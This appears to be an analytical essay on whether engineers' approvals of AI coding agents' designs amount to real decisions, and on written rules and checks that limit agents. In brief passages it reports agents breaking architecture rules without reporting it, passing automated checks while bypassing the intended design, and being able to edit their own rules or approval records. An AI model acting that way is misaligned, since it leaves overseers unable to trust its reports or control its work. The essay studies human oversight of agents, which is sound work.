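Manji's paper describes one small startup, Bashi AI, and Manji directed the agents it describes. One case can't show how often other companies have approvals like these, but the same weakness can arise wherever agents use people's accounts.

Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people. The company had not yet done this when the study ended. Manji also argues that a record of a decision is independent evidence only if the agent couldn't have written it, which rules out relying on an ADR that an agent can edit. The lead developer could approve the ADR for the payments split from an account that no agent can use, before giving the agent the task. The shop would then have separate records of who accepted the split and who approved the code.

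## Whether approving a proposal amounts to deciding it

If the lead developer approves the payments split from an account that no agent can use, the online shop can prove that a person approved it, but not that the person decided it. If the lead developer would have approved whatever the AI design assistant proposed, the assistant made the decision.

### What a real decision needs

For the approval to count as a decision, the lead developer needs four things:

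- **Known alternatives.** They know of at least one other workable design, such as a stricter boundary inside the existing program, and roughly what it would cost.
- **Understood reasons.** They know why the split looks better, well enough to notice if those reasons stop applying.
- **Time.** They can check the claims that matter, such as the extra 60 milliseconds per order.
- **Power to refuse.** They can say no without the head of engineering overruling them or blaming them for the delay.

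These are close to Matthias's conditions for holding someone responsible, and they can be met to different degrees. A lead developer who spends an afternoon on the proposal does more of the deciding than one who spends ten minutes on it.

A practical test of whether an approver is exercising judgement is whether they would have responded differently to a bad proposal. Suppose the assistant had overlooked that the accounting software reads the payments database. A lead developer who would probably have caught this is exercising judgement, but one who would have approved the split anyway is not, even if the real proposal is sound. Both leave the same approval record, so researchers can tell them apart only by planting a flaw and seeing who notices.

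### Approval without close review

Wu and colleagues asked coding-agent users how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The types included reading passwords and other secrets, using the internet or outside tools, and changing database or production settings. Most respondents (64%) often approved at least one type this way. The share was lowest for reading secrets (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside tools (36%).

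About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Most of these careful reviewers (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to rule out a real one. If 67% is right for the others, the true figure for careful reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%.

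Developers who gave agents more autonomy in architecture were more likely to approve all seven types of action without close review. The same was true of planning and security, but not of documentation or research. Those who delegated more also didn't compensate with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. These associations were modest, and a general trust in agents could explain both the delegation and the lack of close review.

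Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning the shop's engineers about careless approvals may therefore change very little.

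Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Their findings about code are more worrying for design. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These respondents lacked time, and in practice they may also have lacked the power to refuse, since refusing meant redoing the work.

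### How a design differs from a command

A request to run a command interrupts a developer's task and is often one of dozens that day. The developer has to predict the command's effect, which may never show up in the code. Architecture proposals arrive less often, usually as documents that the lead developer can reread and show to colleagues, so it should be easier to give them proper attention.

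A wrong design is harder to recognize than a wrong command, because an engineer can look up what a command deletes but must judge whether quicker releases are worth slower orders.

People seem to treat approving a plan differently from approving a permission request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections may be small corrections, and the figures don't show how carefully users read the plans they accepted. But with a rejection rate that high, users aren't approving plans by reflex.

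*Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, gives a higher approval rate for another tool, HULA. HULA requires engineers to approve a plan listing the files it will change, and in one deployment they approved 82% of its plans. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tools and tasks differ. *Waypoint* notes that approving a plan doesn't show how well someone understood it, and cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased people's misplaced trust.

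Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

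Anthropic published these results to support its decision to let software do most of this checking. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful and got bored sooner than they would at work. The experiment is good evidence that people can click through dangerous requests, but the exact rates may not apply to the shop.

These results carry over to architecture only in part. If the payments split reaches the lead developer as a single proposal, it will probably get more thought than a command does. If it arrives in pieces among hundreds of other requests, it may get no more thought than they do. *The number of approvals a team asks for therefore affects whether any one of them is a decision.*

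### Three routes to cognitive debt

Even an approval that gets some attention may add to cognitive debt. Van Heesch and colleagues propose three ways in which this loss of understanding builds up:

1. People accept a decision without understanding the reasons for it.
2. People do think about a decision, but so briefly that they don't remember it.
3. An agent asks for confirmation so often that people consent out of habit ("fly-by approval").

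This is expert opinion, which Van Heesch and colleagues based on one participant's remark and the group's discussion. They didn't measure how much anybody had forgotten. Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the third route, since people noticed less as the requests accumulated. The second route is harder to notice at the time. The lead developer might read the payments proposal, agree with it for good reasons, and months later be unable to say why refunds moved too.

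Other researchers use the term in different ways. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an essay-writing experiment in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people. The researchers proposed that students who repeatedly delegate a task become less able to do it alone, and so delegate more. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) instead applies the term to a team that gradually loses its shared understanding of its system.

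*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) has a more useful definition for the shop, which is that the debt is the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. Practitioners said these gaps surfaced when somebody had to change or explain the code. By this definition, the lead developer needs to understand why payments are separate, though not everything the agent wrote, because they will need that reason when the refund trouble appears.

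It is unclear how quickly such gaps grow. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* notes that few studies have measured gaps in understanding of real software.

### The first workable answer

One focus group participant feared that an AI's first workable answer could also hide better ones, saying, "The solution space is actually much bigger, and I'm blind to it." This too is opinion, but observations of people designing provide some evidence for it.

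The 18 pairs of professionals in the study by Jackson and colleagues had up to 90 minutes to design an app for finding bicycle parking on a campus. Many started from the model's answer, and only three pairs looked for an alternative, by putting similar prompts into two separate chats, repeating a prompt, or clearing the conversation and starting again.

Most participants did examine the answers carefully, checking them against the requirements, correcting mistakes and removing features that nobody had asked for. One pair kept only three of the ten quality requirements that the model suggested. So a person can review a proposal thoroughly and still not consider alternatives to it. At the shop, the lead developer might find every mistake in the plan for a separate payment service without asking whether to leave payments where they are.

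Jackson and colleagues suspect that giving the model most or all of the requirements led some pairs to settle on its first appealing suggestion. This is awkward for the shop, because giving an assistant more context is also the obvious remedy when it doesn't know the business.

The study has two large limits. Its sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. It also had no comparison group without AI, which matters because people at a whiteboard settle on their first idea too. The model's answers sometimes prompted people to think. When one pair asked it to recommend an architecture for the app's server side, it described the trade-offs between two approaches and left the choice to them.

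For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 students and professionals program for an hour each. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and labelled those that showed signs of a cognitive bias. They found such signs in 56.4% of the actions that involved a language model and in about 44% of the others.

One of the biases was fixation, which means sticking to an early assumption despite evidence against it. It appeared in 76 of the 808 actions involving a model, and developers later had to undo or discard 43% of those. One participant copied file-reading code from ChatGPT and got an error. They blamed the programming environment and kept rerunning copies of the code before noticing that the file's location was wrong. These were coding tasks, and the researchers had to judge what counted as bias, so the percentages are weak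 evidence of how often architects get stuck on an AI's design.

Evidence from other kinds of design is mixed. *FocusGen* (2026) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people who used AI image generators had fewer and less varied ideas than people who used traditional sources of inspiration. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), AI suggestions helped designers get past their fixed ideas. One participant said the AI found surprising combinations "even within the range I had explored".

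Timing may explain this. That participant had explored the options before the AI suggested anything, so the suggestion widened the search. If the AI answers first, the person may never start searching. Neither study tested this explanation, and the tasks were very different from software architecture.

### Whether people still steer the work

One reply to these worries is that people keep control in ways that approval figures don't measure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, less often approved four of the seven action types without close review, including changes to production settings and destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A diagram of which parts of the shop call which others, before and after the split, might do the same for a design.

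Most other reviewing habits showed no such link. The researchers could test 76 combinations of habit and action type, and they found a significant link in six. One of those links was in the opposite direction, as developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secrets without close review.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

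The Decoder, a news site, reported the same data under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. It is also unclear how closely people watch. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, whereas *Waypoint* cites interviews in which experienced developers rarely monitored agents while they worked.

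Interrupting an agent works best for mistakes that people can recognise as they happen. An engineer can stop an agent that starts deleting the wrong files, but may not notice for hours that it has put refunds on the wrong side of a new service's boundary, because the code can still look fine.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that people still decide. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

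That fits what engineers say they want. But the measure is a share of decisions and doesn't weight them by importance, so a person could make most of the planning decisions in a session and leave the most important one to Claude. The study also classed the choice of programming language as execution, though many architects would call it architectural. And when Claude proposes an approach and the user types "yes", it is debatable whose decision that was, and the figure would need to settle that question.

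### Shallow review before AI

A third reply is that human review was never very deep. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* acknowledges that developers have long worked with an incomplete understanding of complex systems. In the conference talk *Who Is Actually Making the Architectural Decisions Right Now?*, Baas-Schwegler (2026) says that developers have always made architecture decisions without saying so.

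In a rough comparison with an earlier study of programming without language models, Zhou and colleagues used the same list of biases and found signs of bias in 47% of actions, against 46% in the earlier study. Developers in the newer study undid or discarded only 25% of their actions, compared with 53% in the earlier one. They may have wasted less effort, or they may have missed mistakes that would surface after the hour-long session.

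A lead developer who skimmed and approved a colleague's payments design in 2020 was hardly deciding it, so it would be unfair to hold approvals of AI's work to a higher standard. But the colleague had thought the design through. When an agent produces the design and the lead developer only skims it, perhaps nobody at the company has ever understood it.

Many of the developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expected AI to produce far more code for people to review, and one foresaw "an overwhelming amount of reading". A team that could barely manage shallow reviews of its own work may be unable to do even those when there is more code to review.

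### Designing first and asking the AI second

The simplest way for people to keep exercising judgement is to produce their own design before they see the AI's. The lead developer and the payments engineers might sketch two arrangements for payments, then ask the assistant for its proposal and discuss every difference. They would already know some alternatives, and each disagreement would give them a reason to look more closely.

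One pair in the study by Jackson and colleagues worked roughly this way. They drew up their own data model (a plan of what information the app stores), then asked the language model for one and compared the two. One of them said the language model "caught some stuff I missed". That is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test whether pairs who designed first ended up with better designs. Designing first also takes effort that AI was supposed to save, though perhaps less than it seems, because a participant who designed without the language model doubted that explaining the problem to it would be any quicker than solving the problem.

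Asking the AI for several proposals takes less effort, and the pair who put similar prompts into separate chats did so deliberately. Several proposals help less if they all follow the same familiar pattern, as GPT-5.4's board-game designs did. The lead developer would probably learn more by asking for the strongest argument for leaving payments in the main program.

InfoQ's *Where Architects Sit in the Era of AI*, an article by participants in a training programme for architects, recommends what it calls "deliberate friction". Teams would hold some design sessions without AI, treat its proposals as hypotheses to test, and record the options they rejected and where a person exercised judgement. These are the participants' opinions, and the article reports no tests of them. Recording human judgement could easily become a formality, because an entry such as "Reviewed by the lead developer" proves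 little. The entry would be harder to write without thinking if it had to include what the lead developer changed and what would have made them refuse the proposal.

Baas-Schwegler would rather have teams work out the architecture together than have someone review the AI's output afterwards. For payments, this would involve the three engineers who know the refund code before there is a finished proposal to defend. Several people would also understand the decision, which matters if two of them are about to leave.

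Tools can help by making a proposal easier to question. *Waypoint* argues that plans should show their assumptions, sources, decisions and success criteria, so that a person can revise one part at a time. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites a small experiment by Chou and colleagues, with 16 participants, in which a graph-based display shifted developers' understanding of agent-written projects towards the relationships between components. Architects need to understand those relationships most.

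Practices like these may help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result. A company can change the last two. The shop could reasonably try these practices, although *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) states that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

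A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give experienced engineers a trade-off like the payments split, have half of them sketch a design before seeing an AI's proposal, and plant a structural flaw in some of the proposals. They could count the alternatives each engineer considered and the flaws each caught. Three months later, they could ask the engineers to explain the design without looking at the record. The shop can try the last part itself by asking the lead developer in the spring why payments are a separate service.

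## Design choices agents make unasked, and the written rules that limit them

Engineers can approve or refuse only the choices they notice. A feature request rarely specifies how to build the feature, so a coding agent has to decide part of the structure itself. The engineer then sees that structure, if at all, as ordinary lines in a pull request. Some teams try to make these decisions beforehand, in written rules for the agent.

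### How a small request settles structure

Suppose a payments engineer at the online shop asks an agent to show customers the status of their refunds on the order page. To get the status, the agent could have the page query the payments tables directly, call a function in the payments code, or read a copy stored with each order. It might also add a library that keeps the page up to date, which would give the shop another dependency to maintain.

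Customers would see the same thing however the agent got the status, and the same tests would pass. But a direct query makes the order page depend on the layout of the payments data, and a dozen such queries would make payments much harder to split off. The engineer who approves the pull request sees a short query that works, and technically approves the dependency without being asked whether orders should read payments data at all.

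*Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems built largely by prompting, describes a similar problem. The early prototypes ran their AI tasks synchronously, so the program waited for each one to finish. Prompting produced working prototypes quickly, but stabilising them took deliberate architecture decisions and repeated corrections. The generated code contained about as much architectural detail as the prompts did.

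Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, call this "vibe architecting", meaning that prompts shape the architecture and nobody deliberately designs it or records the decisions. The name comes from "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term for building software by describing it in plain language. From a survey of six tools, they identified five ways in which agents make architecture decisions:

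- **Choice of model.** Different models structure code differently, so switching models can change the design.
- **Division of work.** When an agent gives parts of a task to sub-agents, the way it divides the task can determine the system's modules.
- **Default settings.** Without rules from the developer, an agent falls back on what was common in its training data.
- **Templates and whole-project generation.** One prompt can settle the framework, database, login system and hosting together.
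- **Integration protocols.** The tool determines how the new system connects to other services.

Agents make these choices together within seconds, usually without an architecture decision record (ADR). To illustrate this, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts.

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Storage | Main parts |
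|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | A JSON file | Question loader, chat handler |
| Answers in a fixed data format, with checks | 472 | 4 | None | Format checker, retry handler, fallback |
| An agent that can search, look up accounts and call in a person | 827 | 6 | An SQLite database | Tool registry, agent loop, data store |

Konrad and colleagues describe these as three wordings of one task, but I think they are closer to three tasks. A chatbot that looks up customers' accounts needs more parts than one that answers common questions, whoever builds it. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and they present the result as an illustration rather than proof.

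The database is more interesting than the line counts. In Konrad and colleagues' summary, the third prompt listed three tools and didn't mention a database, so someone who read and approved that prompt would not have known they were getting one.

They expect some of this extra structure to disappear as models improve. For example, a model that always returns valid data needs no format checker. But a system whose model can use tools will always need code to run those tools.

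### How instructions change where the code goes

*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) reports a much larger measurement. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the same 60 change requests, one after another, on a sample pet clinic application. Each request added or revised a business rule.

The application came in two versions. In the Spring version, the usual way to add a rule is to add statements to an existing method. In the OfficeFloor version, each rule becomes a new function in a pipeline. Sagenschneider tested both versions under five conditions:

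- the change request alone;
- the request plus a paragraph asking for well-structured code;
- the request plus an automated quality check, which could trigger one round of restructuring;
- the request plus the formula used to score the structure;
- the request plus a second AI agent that reviewed each change, after which the first agent acted on the review.

Ten runs of each combination produced 6,000 implementations. The total complexity of the finished code differed by only 7% to 20%, depending on the measure, but the complexity was distributed differently. In the Spring version, 34% of all changes were in a single file when the agent got only the request, compared with 12% when it also got the formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the figure was 11% with only the request.

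Sagenschneider summarised the effect of the first four conditions as a spread: the highest average minus the lowest, divided by the mean of the four. For the share of changes in one file, the spread was 110% in Spring and 11% in OfficeFloor, a ratio of 10. Across eleven measures of where complexity and changes ended up, the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 10.0. The effect was strongest on these measures, and the median ratio across all 200 measures was only 1.38. Of the five conditions, only the AI reviewer clearly shifted the OfficeFloor version, raising the share of changes in one file from 11% to 15%.

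So how far an instruction changes the structure depends on the structure already there. A more even spread of changes isn't necessarily better, since measures of comprehension, cost and time all favoured the more concentrated code. The formula may also have made the code fail tests more often. Late in the Spring runs, the code passed every test for all the rules so far at only 3% of checkpoints with the formula, compared with 27% without it, although each new rule worked when the agent added it.

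Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, one of the two frameworks compared, and tested only one model on one part of one small application. The study still shows that adding a sentence about good structure to a feature request can change how the code is distributed, though few people would think of adding that sentence as an architecture decision.

### Agents with and without a described architecture

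In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) tested what happens when an agent receives a design as well as a list of features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a task-management system six times, three times from the functional requirements alone and three times with a plain-prose description of the architecture as well. In that architecture, services never call each other and communicate only through an event bus, a component that passes messages between them.

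| Measure | Requirements only | With architecture description |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 10) | 5.08 | 8.42 |
| Adherence to the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Compliance with constraints | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Automated compliance check | 96.8% | 100% |

All six systems handled every specified type of request. In the three built from requirements alone, the agent put the data in a shared store instead of using an event bus.

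Canedo concludes that architectural guidance improves quality by more than three points. I read the result more narrowly. On adherence and constraints, an agent lost points for not following a design it had never seen, and a shared store may suit a small task manager well. The rise in code quality is fairer evidence of a benefit, but each condition had only three runs, and the judge was also Sonnet 4.6. The automated check's results barely changed. The experiment shows fairly clearly that this agent mostly followed a design when given one and otherwise chose its own.

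If agents often choose badly, the structure of real projects should get worse after they adopt agents. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked for this decline in 151 open-source Java projects, 74 of which had visibly adopted coding agents. They counted architectural smells, which are dependency patterns that tend to make a system harder to maintain, such as circular dependencies between parts. They compared the change after adoption with the change in similar projects that had no detectable agent use.

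The number of smells hardly changed (up 1.1%, with a 95% interval from about −8% to +11%), so smells per line fell only because the amount of code grew by 12.8%.

This is good evidence that agents don't quickly wreck established projects, but we can learn less from it about the design choices they make unasked. Larsen and Moghaddam followed projects for only six months after adoption, and they note that smells don't capture whether code follows the intended design. If the shop's order page reads the payments tables directly, it might not create a circular dependency or any other smell, even if the lead developer would have forbidden it.

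Established projects may also be safer because agents imitate the code they find. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on choices between two equally workable ways of writing something, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no examples to copy, all four models had the same preferences. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

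Agents adopted a pattern in 96% of trials when it appeared in three files for the feature they were extending, but in only 4% when the three files were for a similar feature. If the shop's order code already queries the payments tables in a few places, an agent working on the order page will probably add another such query.

### Written rules, automated checks and the harness

The shop could stop this with a rule. Agents load instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session, and teams use these files to describe their project and set limits. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) gives the reason for writing limits down: AI-generated code doesn't automatically respect hidden design decisions or unstated constraints.

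Zhu and colleagues found that agents usually follow a clear rule even when all the existing code goes against it. In tests with two of the models, agents produced working code of the requested kind in 59 of 60 trials when given a written rule that took priority over existing code, in 38 of 60 when given an example of the desired code, and in none when given no guidance. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the figure from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. These tests covered only small choices within a single feature. An agent can easily tell when it is returning an ID, but it may not recognise that a query crosses a boundary the team cares about.

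Teams can also turn some rules into automated checks. ArchUnit, for example, lets engineers write structural rules as code, so a forbidden dependency makes a test fail, as a bug would. These checks work even when the agent doesn't follow the instruction file.

Participants in the July 2026 focus group called the setup around the model a harness. One defined it as "everything that's not the LLM and not the chatbot", including instructions, company standards and checks on the output. It also includes past decisions. One participant said that agents have the memory of a "one-day fly" and that ADRs help make up for it. Van Heesch and colleagues note that one vocal participant introduced most of the idea, although others took it up. They distinguish a harness, which governs how agents build a system, from tools like ArchUnit, which check the finished system.

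One participant's team had a rules document that "only humans can touch". It told developers and agents how to work, and the team didn't let AI edit it because it had to be precise and short. These documents can include choices with large consequences, such as requiring every service to run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. The group broadly agreed that people should write these rules, but the human-only document was one team's practice.

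Other teams let agents help write the rules. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects and found that about a quarter of the files had visible signs of agent involvement when developers first added them. That doesn't show who chose the rules, since an agent may only have typed up a person's decisions. But if an agent can edit the rules that limit it, a team can't assume that a person chose them.

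Putting human decisions into written rules can save a lot of attention. The lead developer decides once who may read the payments tables and doesn't have to spot every query that breaks the rule. One focus group participant went further, saying "Whoever did the harness, did the architecture" about people who build applications from rough descriptions and skip the architecture.

According to Konrad and colleagues, the app builders Bolt.new, Lovable and v0 all use React, TypeScript and Tailwind by default, so someone who asks one of them for a to-do list gets technologies that the tool's makers chose. Other harnesses leave most design questions open. If a shop's written rules don't mention where to keep refund statuses, whoever wrote them hasn't made that decision. The agent will make it, probably by copying nearby code.

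### Rules that were never true

Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of statement in instruction files against the code. They estimate that about 2.2% of the 41,090 statements about the location of files and folders were wrong. Rules about which parts of a program may depend on which others were much less reliable. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written.

In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so many of the rules seem to have described a goal rather than existing practice. One project banned Go's standard `encoding/json` library from its business code, which used it in 107 places. A new colleague would probably ask about the conflict, but an agent often gets no explanation of whether to follow the rule or the existing code.

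The experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents would usually follow the rule if it explicitly took priority over existing code. Ghimire and Damian recommend that teams label goals as goals, list the current exceptions and use automated checks for important rules. They also cite a census of popular projects in which 74% of instructions to agents came without a reason.

Few new violations appeared after the false rules were written. Developers and agents made 7,480 later changes that could have broken a rule, and only 14 did. Changes with signs of agent involvement broke rules more often (0.29% compared with 0.16%), but 14 cases are far too few to establish a difference. Most of the projects had also had their instruction files for only a couple of months.

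Automated checks also have gaps. Ghimire and Damian could turn only about half of the dependency rules they found into something a program could test. In 11 of Canedo's 90 main trials, an automated checker found no violations, but the AI judge gave a score of 5 or less for following the constraints. Some of those systems obeyed the ban on services importing each other's code but connected the services in another way that bypassed the event bus.

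### Cases the author did not foresee

Canedo's task manager also shows that sensible rules can conflict. When someone comments on a task, the system has to notify the person assigned to it. The comment service didn't have that person's name, and the rules prevented it from querying the task service. Some agents followed the rules by having the component that receives requests pass the name along. Others used awkward workarounds or broke a rule without reporting it. An agent that stopped to report the conflict would have let the author decide how to resolve it.

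Adding more rules to cover such cases can make agents perform worse. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points as tasks gained structural constraints.

It is also hard to tell whether a harness is sound before something goes wrong. "Nobody even knows how to do quality assurance of that asset," said one focus group participant. Van Heesch and colleagues explain that good results don't prove the harness is sound, because the task may have been easy or the model capable enough to manage without it.

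Engineers can test part of a harness the way Zhu and colleagues tested their rules. The shop could give an agent the same ten feature requests with and without its payments rule, and count how often the order code queries the payments tables. That would show whether the rule changes what the agent does, but not whether the rule makes the shop better off, which may depend on whether the shop ever splits off payments.

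### Who answers for a poor rule

Suppose the shop's instruction file requires code to retry any failed payment request three times. The rule's author was thinking of refund lookups, which are harmless to repeat. An agent applies the rule to charges, and a payments engineer approves the change because it complies with the rule. When the reply to a successful charge is lost, the code sends the charge again and the customer pays twice.

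The rule's author has the most to explain, because the rule was too broad and the risk of a repeated charge was foreseeable. The engineer who approved the change is also accountable if they had time to read it and knew that replies could get lost. But if the head of engineering had told reviewers to check only whether changes followed the rules, blaming the engineer alone would put them in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

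Responsibility is harder to assign if the rule was sensible when its author wrote it. Perhaps the payments code only handled lookups at the time, and charges came later. Someone should have revisited the rule then, and if that was nobody's job, the head of engineering has to explain why. The author may also have left the company, as two of the shop's payments engineers are about to do. A rule needs a current owner as well as an author so that someone can answer for it years later.

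If a poor choice came from a vendor's default settings, the vendor made it, but vendor contracts generally leave the company using those settings responsible for the result. The company would have to explain to its own customers why it relied on a default that nobody there had examined.

### One rule for payments

The lead developer could write this in a file that only people may edit:

> Only code in the payments folder may read or write the payments tables. All other code must use the functions that payments provides. This rule takes priority over existing code. The accounting export is exempt until 31 March. If a task seems to need another exception, stop and ask the lead developer, who owns this rule. The rule exists because we may move payments into a separate service and do not want new connections that would make this harder.

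The rule includes its priority, its known exception and its reason, which many rules in open-source projects lack. It would also need a technical control. A check of imports between files could miss a database query written as plain text. The shop could block such queries by giving the rest of the program a database account that can't open the payments tables, and giving the accounting export a separate account.

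| Question | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| May the order page query the payments tables? | Forbids it |
| May the accounting export keep doing so? | Allows it until 31 March, when someone has to decide what replaces it |
| Which functions should payments provide? | Leaves it open, so an agent could add one that exposes all the data |
| May the order code keep its own copy of refund statuses? | Leaves it open, if the copy comes through a payments function |
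| Should payments become a separate service? | Leaves it open, but keeps the split from getting harder |

The copied statuses are the most likely to cause trouble. An agent could fetch each status through the proper function and store it with the order without breaking the rule. The shop would then have two records of each refund, and customers might see "pending" after the money had arrived. The lead developer could ban copies as well, but a copy might be the right choice if the order page has to keep working while payments are down. The rule doesn't require the agent to stop and ask before storing a copy, because doing so doesn't need an exception.
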